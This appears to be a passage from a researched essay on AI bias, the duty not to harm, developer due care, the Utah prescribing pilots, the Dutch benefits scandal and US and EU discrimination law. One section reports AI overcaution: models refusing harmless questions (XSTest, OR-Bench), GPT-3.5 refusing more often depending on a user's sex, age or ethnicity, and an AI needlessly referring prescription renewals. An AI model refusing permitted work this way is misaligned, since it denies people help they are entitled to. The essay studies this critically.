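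It also matters who bears the risk. A surgical patient takes both the risk and the likely benefit, whereas a fraud-detection tool saves a city money by imposing investigations on people who have done nothing wrong. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. People would feel very differently about the policies if the victims of one were random and the victims of the other were all poor African Americans. Beckers and colleagues propose adding up the harm to everyone and then adding a penalty, *α*, if the average harm in some identifiable group exceeds the population's average by more than *β*. Somebody still has to choose *α*, *β* and the groups. If all 1,000 victims belong to a group of 5,000 and each suffers one unit of harm, the average harm is 0.2 in the group and 0.01 in the population, so the penalty applies when *β* is 0.1.

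Whether a harm is undue also depends on whether those responsible took due care, which the next section discusses.

### Lost opportunities, poorer service and demeaning portrayal

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022) reviews computing research and sorts the harms of algorithms into types. Three are particularly relevant to bias: lost opportunities and resources, poorer service, and demeaning portrayal. Researchers had studied lost opportunities and demeaning portrayal in more depth than some of the other types, and agreed more about them.

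The philosopher Joseph Raz defined harm as diminishing a person's prospects, so lost opportunities count as harm. The American health-care tool harmed sick Black patients in this way if they would otherwise have received extra care. But places were limited, so a better tool would have taken some from healthier White patients. Losing that benefit would not have been an undue harm if places should go to the people who need them most.

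Poorer service is harder to classify as harm. Suppose a voice assistant often misunderstands speakers of a regional dialect. They may still be better off than with no assistant, so their complaint is mainly about fairness. If a government office then closes its telephone line and makes everyone use the assistant, the same errors can leave those speakers worse off than before.

Demeaning portrayal is the hardest type of harm to measure with a formula. When a language model associates a group with unpleasant words, perhaps no particular person's life would have gone better without that answer. If harm consists only of distress, the portrayal harms only the people who see it and are distressed by it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit suggested that a list of things that are bad for people might include being deprived of dignity. On that view, a demeaning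 portrayal could harm members of the group who never see it. Portrayals can also contribute to other harms, for example if an employer's model applies the same stereotype when it screens applicants.

### Equal harm and unequal help

A system can harm everyone equally or help everyone unequally. Suppose a city is considering two tools to replace the staff who choose which welfare applicants to investigate. The staff now send 20% of blameless applicants in each of two groups for investigation. The table shows the share that each tool would send.

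| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | 20% | 20% |
| Tool 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Tool 2 | 15% | 5% |

Tool 1 satisfies the requirement of equal false positive rates, but Tool 2, which does not, subjects fewer blameless people in both groups to investigation. If the tools are otherwise alike, Tool 2 is clearly better, and raising group B's rate to 15% to match group A's would be levelling down.

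Tool 2 may still harm some people even if it improves the average outcome for their group. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the staff, 12% of blameless people in group A will face an investigation they would otherwise have avoided (15% of the 80% whom staff would have left alone), as will 4% of blameless people in group B.

Fairness and non-maleficence also involve different counterfactuals. Counterfactual fairness involves imagining the same person in another group, while counterfactual harm involves imagining a different decision for the person in their actual group.

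Fairness and non-maleficence overlap when people are entitled to equal treatment. If the default is the current staff's rate of 20%, Tool 2 helps group A on average. If the city owes group A the same protection that Tool 2 gives group B, the default is 5%, and Tool 2 harms group A by investigating three times as many blameless people as it should. Calling Tool 2 harmful to group A as a whole is therefore a claim about what the city owes the group's members.

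## What the duty not to harm requires of developers

Anyone who builds a system that affects thousands of people will probably harm some of them. Doctors have the same problem, because almost every treatment carries some risk. Medical ethicists therefore consider whether the doctor took due care, as well as whether the patient came to harm.

### Due care

In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress specify non-maleficence as a standard of due care for people who impose risks on others. They define due care as taking appropriate care to avoid causing harm, as the circumstances demand of a reasonable and prudent person. The goal must also justify the risk, so a grave risk needs a correspondingly important goal. An emergency can justify risks that would otherwise be unacceptable.

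*Health Care Ethics II*, a US Army training course, defines negligence as failing to take the care expected of a reasonable person. Beauchamp and Childress count both knowing and careless failures as negligence. A company is negligent if it sells a diagnostic tool knowing that it often misjudges older patients, or without checking whether it does.

What counts as reasonable depends on what people know at the time. Before 2019, the maker of the American health-care tool might have argued that predicting cost was normal in its industry, though normal practice is a poor standard if the whole industry is careless. A company that builds a similar tool today would have a much weaker argument, because the study of the earlier tool showed how to detect the problem.

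### Steps from design to remedy

Due care is too general to tell a developer what to do on a particular day. Applied to an AI system, it suggests eight steps:

1. Identify who could be hurt, including people who never use the system, such as job applicants.
2. Choose what to compare the system with, which is usually current practice.
3. Test it separately for each group, under the conditions in which people will use it.
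4. Decide whether the benefits justify releasing it, or building it at all.
5. Release it in stages, so that early mistakes affect few people.
6. Monitor what happens to the people affected.
7. Correct the system or withdraw it if it does more harm than expected.
8. Give people a way to find out about a decision, challenge it and get compensation.

It is more sensible to compare a system with current practice than with perfection, which would rule out every tool and every human expert. But the comparison should cover the total harm as well as the error rate. Suppose caseworkers investigate 1,000 people a year and 20% of the investigations are needless. A tool that lowers that share to 10% looks better, but if it is so cheap that the city investigates 10,000 people, needless investigations rise from 200 to 1,000.

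The fourth step includes the option of not building the system. That is the right choice if a mistake would cause severe harm that is hard to reverse, the people affected cannot refuse, and the expected benefit is small. It may also be right if nobody can obtain the data needed to tell whether the system works.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023 for voluntary use, covers similar ground. It divides the work into four functions:

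| NIST function | What it involves | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Establish the purpose, the setting and who could be affected | 1 and 2 |
| Measure | Test and track the risks, including bias | 3 and 6 |
| Manage | Decide whether to proceed, respond to problems and deactivate the system if necessary | 4, 5 and 7 |
| Govern | Assign responsibility and set policies for the other three | All |

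The framework's eighth step also includes ways to appeal against a system's decisions. The framework advises organisations to stop development or deployment when a risk is unacceptable, but lets them decide how much risk to tolerate. A company could therefore follow the whole procedure and still release a tool that harms too many people. Due care is more demanding because it also requires the goal to justify the risk.

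### A staged release in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Users of its app answer questions and scan their faces from five angles. The system can prescribe only approved treatments applied to the skin. It must block or refer children, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

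The company's plan has three stages, as described in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral |

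The state describes the reviews the same way, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to physician review of every prescription.

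Before the pilot began, the state also tried to identify who might be harmed. Its application form, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks which vulnerable people could use a product, such as minors or people who do not speak English. Officials then try to make a demonstration version fail, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

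Meeting the conditions for moving between stages is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of the first 500 does, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams, which rarely do serious damage, but not for a heart drug.

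An average agreement rate can also hide failures in a small group. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see. If physicians reject four of the system's prescriptions for these patients and none of the others, the agreement rate is 96%. The system would qualify for the next stage even though physicians rejected 40% of its prescriptions for dark-skinned patients. The state's general reporting requirements include agreement rates, referrals and complaints, but not results by skin tone, although each company's agreement can specify further measures.

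Physicians' agreement with an AI system is also an imperfect measure of whether a prescription was right. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of its decisions to renew, and the figure rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. The second physician apparently sided with the system in most of the disagreements. Two physicians and an AI system can make the same mistake, so the state needs to know whether patients recover.

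In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot because they feared that the AI would renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop the pilot at that stage, but the board was also worried about the later phases, in which physicians would no longer approve every renewal.

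Outside experts also disagreed. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, sees the review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards as a meaningful safeguard. Bressman (2026) called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

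The state has since tightened the Doctronic agreement. Originally, the AI could qualify for the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 in each group of medications, so it can't qualify on common drugs and then start renewing ones it has rarely handled. The state also removed two drugs from the approved list.

Patients in the acne pilot keep their usual legal remedies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. The company must also carry insurance for such claims or set aside its own money to pay them.

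### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority took almost none of these steps with a system it introduced in 2013 to find errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. Parents in the Netherlands pay for daycare and claim the cost back from the state. The system gave each claim a risk score, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* reports that nationality was one of the factors. The model included the category "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and gave people without Dutch citizenship higher scores, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

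The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, stopped their benefits and demanded repayments that sometimes exceeded €100,000. Most of those accused had low incomes, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected, as Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes. Families fell into poverty, couples separated and some people killed themselves, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

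Asking who could be hurt would have shown that these parents could not afford to lose the benefit, since they had already paid for daycare. A test by group would have compared how often the authority wrongly accused Dutch and non-Dutch parents. Monitoring might have revealed the damage years earlier. Instead, journalists uncovered much of it, and in 2020 they also revealed that the authority had for two decades kept secret blacklists that included unproven suspicions. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that being on a blacklist raised a parent's risk score, and that people could not find out why they were listed or defend themselves.

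The algorithm contributed to the harm by helping choose whom to investigate, but officials decided what happened next. For years they reclaimed a family's entire benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and the courts let them do so until 2019. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the families it selected would still have faced ruinous repayment demands. A developer who considers only the accuracy of the scores will miss this sort of harm.

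Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva explain in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* that Amnesty wants the law to ban data on nationality and ethnicity, and proxies for them, from risk scores used to identify potential fraud suspects. A ban on using nationality is easy to enforce, but excluding every proxy as well might leave almost nothing to build a model from. That may be acceptable when people who are falsely accused face such severe penalties.

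Public agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still use similar systems, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page.

### How AI companies state the duty

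The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everyone the model might hurt, because people may use it to write poems, screen job applicants and answer medical questions. The large companies have therefore written general rules for how their models should behave.

OpenAI's latest Model Spec, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), includes minimising harm among its five values, but its foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, within limits that the company sets. Microsoft's draft code puts human control first, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must let people shut it down and must abandon a task if it cannot finish without bypassing the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training.

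Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude comes closest of the three to due care. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, but otherwise directs the model to weigh harms against benefits. The model should consider how likely and severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and whether the model would cause it directly or only help someone else cause it.

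Human control and faithfulness to a user's intentions protect people from a system that pursues its own aims, but they do little for a job applicant if the employer wants to discriminate. That applicant depends on the limits the developer sets and on how much weight the model gives to people outside the conversation. Outsiders can easily check whether a model followed a firm rule. Weighing harms and benefits can handle situations nobody foresaw, but reasonable people may disagree about whether the model weighed them well.

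These documents mostly concern how the model behaves, while due care is a duty of people. A model can refuse a harmful request, but it can't commission tests of how it performs for different groups, withdraw itself from sale or compensate someone it has injured. The company has to do those things, however well its model behaves.

### The cost of refusing too much

A developer can make a model look safer by having it refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The model Llama 2 refused 38% of the questions outright with its standard instructions and 14% without those instructions. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that models that refused a larger share of dangerous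 requests usually refused a larger share of harmless ones too.

Refusals can also be biased. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of its user and then asked for censored or illegal information. It refused more often when the user was described as young, female or Asian-American. Some of these requests should be refused, but the user's sex is no reason to refuse one person and help another.

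These models are old, and developers have since worked to reduce needless refusals. But systems still have to decide when to be cautious. Doctronic's AI referred 28% of renewal requests to a physician, and clinicians considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. So it referred about 9% of all requests unnecessarily. An unnecessary referral takes a physician's time and may delay a patient's medicine, but in this setting it is probably better than wrongly renewing a dangerous drug.

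Whether a refusal harms someone depends on what help they can get elsewhere and what they had before. Someone who can easily find the same answer elsewhere loses a few minutes, but a patient whose clinic has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot may lose access to advice they used to have. Anthropic's constitution recommends thinking about everyone who might plausibly send the same message. If 1,000 people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, nearly all of them want to avoid an accident. Refusing would leave many of them at greater risk and protect almost nobody, because anyone with bad intentions could read the warning on the bottle.

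### Principles without a profession

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that AI companies had borrowed the principles of medicine without the institutions that make them work. He described four differences:

- Doctors share the aim of serving the patient, whereas developers mostly work for companies that have to serve shareholders.
- Medicine has a long history of professional norms about what a good doctor does.
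- Medicine has established ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees and review boards.
- A negligent doctor can lose their licence, but developers usually have no licence to lose.

Mittelstadt suspected that some companies published principles partly to delay regulation. He recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems and holding organisations responsible as well as individuals. Later surveys support part of his argument. In several cited by Carroll and colleagues, developers understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but felt pressure to put performance and innovation first.

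Medicine's institutions don't guarantee that patients are safe either. Government doctors ran the Tuskegee study, and medical review boards became much stronger because of scandals like it. This suggests that AI could acquire similar institutions, but that good principles alone won't produce them. Utah has partly avoided the problem by placing AI prescribing within medicine's existing institutions, where a licensed physician's name is on every prescription.

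One way to fill the gap would be to give developers some of the legal duties of a professional. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies that run AI assistants can owe their users fiduciary duties, like those of a trustee who manages someone else's money. Such duties arise when one party undertakes to act in another's interest, has discretion over things that matter to them, and invites them to rely on its judgement. Lange argues that a company can undertake to act in users' interest through the way it designs an assistant. A company that builds an assistant for advice or companionship presents it as being on the user's side, and the user may confide in it for months without being able to check how the company trains it.

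In this account, a company has four fiduciary duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty forbids it to put its interest in keeping people online ahead of their welfare. Good faith limits its reasons for altering an assistant that people rely on, and candour requires it to tell them about important changes. Care requires it, among other things, to find out whether users are being harmed. A company that could detect a pattern of harm but does not look for it has failed in this duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

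The duty to investigate matters because some harms build up too slowly for a user to notice. Lange gives the example of a chatbot that repeatedly confirms the beliefs of someone prone to delusions. Suppose one person in 1,000 ordinarily develops such a problem each year, and heavy use of a chatbot raises the rate to 1.5 in 1,000. No user could detect the difference, but a million heavy users would have about 1,500 cases instead of 1,000, a far larger increase than chance would explain. The company would still have to check whether people at risk were simply more likely to become heavy users.

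Lange recommends monitoring users as a whole for gradual as well as sudden harm, and deciding in advance what to do when a problem appears. Independent reviewers should be able to examine the company's decisions and its claims about what monitoring would cost. Lange acknowledges that monitoring also gives the company more power over its users, because it has to observe them more closely.

Legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object to a broader version of this idea that covers all digital platforms. They argue that a company whose profits depend on its users' attention has a conflict of interest built into its business, and that calling it a fiduciary could discourage stronger regulation. Lange responds by applying the duties only to assistants that people rely on over time, and by requiring a company to stop an activity if it can't keep its commercial interests from influencing decisions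 about users.

Even if that answer succeeds, fiduciary duties would not fill the gap Mittelstadt identified in most of the bias cases described earlier. A company owes these duties to its users, but when an employer screens CVs with a language model, the employer is the user. The rejected applicants never relied on the model, and neither did the parents whom the Dutch tax authority accused. The duty not to harm protects them anyway, because it does not depend on a prior relationship. A fiduciary duty also covers some conduct that harms nobody. A trustee who invests a client's money in the trustee's own business breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client makes a profit.

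### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

The developer and the deployer are often different organisations, and each may assume the other has done the testing. An employer might say it bought a reputable product, while the developer might say the employer wrote the instructions and chose the threshold.

Lange proposes that duties should depend on control. Whoever decides how to train the model is responsible for its training, whoever monitors it is responsible for detecting harm, and organisations that share control also share the duties. Lange wrote this principle for assistants and their users, but it also works well for hiring. Only the developer can change a commercial model's post-training, so it should test for bias before release and tell customers about known weaknesses. The employer controls the job advertisement, the instructions and the number of interviews, so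 it should test that combination. It also sees which applicants the system rejects, and should report problems to the developer.

A developer can forbid customers to use its model for high-risk decisions, which moves some responsibility to customers who ignore the rule. But if the developer knows that many do, due care requires more than prohibiting such use in the terms of service. Responsibility is hardest to assign when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then alter the model and run it privately. Lange leaves that case open. The original developer can at least test the model before publication, since it will have little power to withdraw the model later.

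Nolla is both developer and deployer, and its agreement with Utah makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. But the state also requires a physician to be the prescriber of record for every prescription. In the first stage, physicians approve each prescription, so their responsibility matches their control. By the third stage, a physician may see only one prescription in ten. Blaming that physician for a mistake in one of the other nine would punish someone who could not have prevented it, unless the mistake came from a protocol they had approved.

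Financial incentives could reinforce the link between control and responsibility. *First, Do No Harm* (Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes extending negligence and product liability so that developers pay for harm they could have foreseen, with penalties proportional to the damage. Insurers would then refuse to cover a product unless its developer had reduced the risks during design. This would give companies a reason to test early. However, insurers can set sensible conditions only if they know how often such systems fail, and victims will not file claims for harm they never discover.

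## What the law requires

Discrimination law prohibits organisations from treating some groups worse than others without adequate justification, while liability law allows injured people to seek compensation whatever group they belong to. The EU and Colorado have added duties that apply before anyone shows that a system has done harm. None of these laws specifies which mathematical definition of fairness developers should use.

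### Two kinds of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws cover age and disability. An employer can break any of these laws in two ways.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, for example by instructing a language model to reject women. Disparate impact requires no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded more Black applicants than White ones and had no significant relation to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company.

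Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim that reaches trial has three steps, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The National Women's Law Center (2026) gives the example of showing that a practice predicts who will perform well.
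3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose a screening tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, mainly because it marks applicants down for gaps in employment. The women's selection rate is 60% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule, and with enough applicants, chance could not explain the difference. The employer responds with evidence that higher scorers do better work. The women will lose unless they can identify an alternative, such as a model that ignores career gaps, predicts performance equally well and selects 44% of men and 40% of women.

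The first step often compares selection rates, as demographic parity does, but an employer may keep a gap it can justify. At the third step, it matters legally whether an equally accurate model would discriminate less. Applicants can rarely search for such a model themselves, because the employer or its supplier has the existing model and the data.

### Why correcting a model by race is risky

An employer could remove a racial gap by setting a lower threshold for the group its tool selects less often. But two applicants with the same score would then get different decisions because of their race, which is disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race or sex.

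The leading case on this conflict is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this broke the law. Before doing this, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate impact case, and a difference in results alone is not enough.

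Group thresholds are the legally riskiest way to reduce bias, because they use race in each decision. Reweighing and penalties during training are safer because they can use race only while the developer builds the model. Choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models before anyone applies is probably safer still. In *Ricci*, the Court faulted New Haven for discarding test results after candidates had earned them, but it said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

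In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives members of majority groups the same protection from disparate treatment as everyone else. Several audits have found language models that favor Black or female applicants, and an employer that relies on such a model could therefore face claims from White or male applicants.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

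On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It was answering a question from Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, the agency that enforces Title VII. The guidelines include the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which tell employers how to check their selection procedures, and separate guidelines on affirmative action.

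The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal outcomes, and that the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that it could not practise itself. Because nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, an employer that could be liable for any such difference has an incentive to even out the numbers by considering race. To avoid this conflict, the Office would use disparate impact only to detect probable intentional discrimination. It draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Voting Rights Act similarly.

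The opinion does not abolish the three steps, but it makes them much harder for applicants:

| Step | Title VII and the EEOC's guidelines | The Office's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity | The applicant also has to allege facts that show the cause when the case begins |
| Justification | The employer shows job-relatedness and business necessity, mainly through a study of whether the procedure is valid | Ordinary requirements are presumed job-related, and a practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose |
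| Alternative | The applicant shows that the employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | The applicant proves that the alternative works as well and costs no more, and loses if this is reasonably debatable |

The change to the second step would matter most for AI. An employer could defend a model that ranks CVs by explaining that it learned from the records of successful employees. That is a rational way to choose staff, even if the records reflect biased managers and the model predicts performance badly. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact is expected to produce a validity study with 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The Office is right that this is a heavy burden for a small firm, but such a study is also how an employer finds out whether its tool works.

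The Office's account of job-relatedness is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. It says courts should presume that requirements such as aptitude tests and high school graduation are job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down very similar requirements in that case. The Office replies that the company in *Griggs* had a history of segregation, so there was a serious risk that it had discriminated on purpose. The Supreme Court, however, wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation".

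The opinion's treatment of race-conscious decisions is also in tension with its third step. The Office argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Yet under the third step, an employer may be liable for refusing an equally effective model with less impact. An employer could therefore be acting on a forbidden purpose if it switches models because the new one narrows a racial gap, but risk a lawsuit if it declines to switch.

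The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the disparate impact standard does not conflict with the Constitution. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the Office misdescribes how the three steps work and offers no evidence that the steps force employers to discriminate. Title VII does not require racial proportionality, and Congress wrote the disparate impact standard into the statute. Kim and Johnson also accuse the Office of ignoring decades of Supreme Court decisions that applied and upheld the standard.

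Kim and Johnson have the better argument about existing law. The second step lets employers keep a practice that they can justify, and employers that overreact to a disparity can already be held liable under *Ricci*. Their argument is weaker as a prediction of future law, because *Callais* shows that the present Supreme Court is willing to narrow a long-established civil rights standard.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not change Title VII, and Kim and Johnson point out that it has no special weight outside the executive branch. Courts can reject it, applicants can still sue employers, and state discrimination laws remain in force. The Office expressly does not address disparate impact claims about age, because age, unlike race, is not a suspect classification under the Constitution.

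The EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases" in employment decisions. Applicants therefore increasingly have to challenge such tools themselves.

### Mobley v. Workday

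The most important American case about AI in hiring is against a software company, Workday, rather than an employer. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruitment software. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He received one rejection less than an hour after applying at 12.55 a.m.

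Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not adequately explained why Workday should be liable or which practice caused the disparity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He then filed a more detailed complaint.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and an employer cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. Under this reasoning, Workday may be an agent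 if its software recommends some candidates and rejects others, but not if the software merely applies an employer's own criteria mechanically.

According to Epstein Becker Green, Lin asked before the ruling whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that rejected every graduate of a historically Black college. An employer using the service might not know about the rule, so it would have no intention to discriminate. Unless the law covered vendors, nobody would be liable for the vendor's deliberate discrimination.

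Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She found that the number and speed of the rejections, together with the allegation of biased training data, made it plausible that an algorithm was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. This was an easy standard to meet, because a court assumes at that stage that the allegations are true. A hundred rejections are weak evidence on their own, since someone with an independent 2% chance of success in each application would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of the time.

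In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with a job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin reasoned in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the applicants' claims share the question of whether such a system disadvantages older people, even though employers give its recommendations different weight. Workday had suggested that the group might number hundreds of millions, but Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason not to notify people.

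Two rulings in 2026 decided which claims could continue. In March, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims about age, as the employment lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. She dismissed some claims under California law but let the plaintiffs amend them. In the latest ruling, on 22 June, she held that California's law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds.

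More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports its main arguments:

- Employers make the decisions, and each chooses whether to switch the features on.
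- Two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data.
- No evidence shows that the software scored most of the people who joined.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument proves little, because most applicants for most jobs hear nothing or receive a rejection. A useful comparison would measure how much more often older applicants fail than younger ones, with and without the feature. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data do not include it. If so, nobody has yet measured the disparity central to the age claim. The point about separate features is stronger, since evidence of bias in one would not be evidence of bias in the other two.

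Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Workday denies all the allegations and says its software looks only at qualifications. No court has decided whether the software discriminates. The age claim and the claims under California law would not depend on the Justice Department's view of Title VII, even if Lin adopted it.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American state law on discrimination by AI. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of each system. These duties were close to the standard of due care in medical ethics.

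The legislature postponed the law and then, in 2026, replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. It still requires an organisation that uses an automated system in an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan, to tell the people affected. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation has to explain the system's role and give them a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

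Notice would help applicants who, like many in the Workday case, cannot tell whether software scored them. But explanations of single decisions are a poor way to detect bias. A rejected woman who learns that her career gap counted against her does not learn how many men the tool accepted, and language models can produce ordinary reasons for decisions that changed only because of race. The 2024 law would have required deployers to look for patterns of bias across decisions themselves. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in Colorado, but someone has to find the disparity before they can use that law.

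### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, keeps the preventive approach that Colorado abandoned. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants, score credit or assess claims for public benefits. Article 10 requires the developer to examine its data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

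If a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires the developer to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into its training, as happened in the simulations of predictive policing. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can recognise their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

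The Act sets no numerical limit on bias. A city that built a tool like Amsterdam's would have to look for disparities, respond to them, and decide for itself whether to measure them by false positive rates, positive predictive values or something else.

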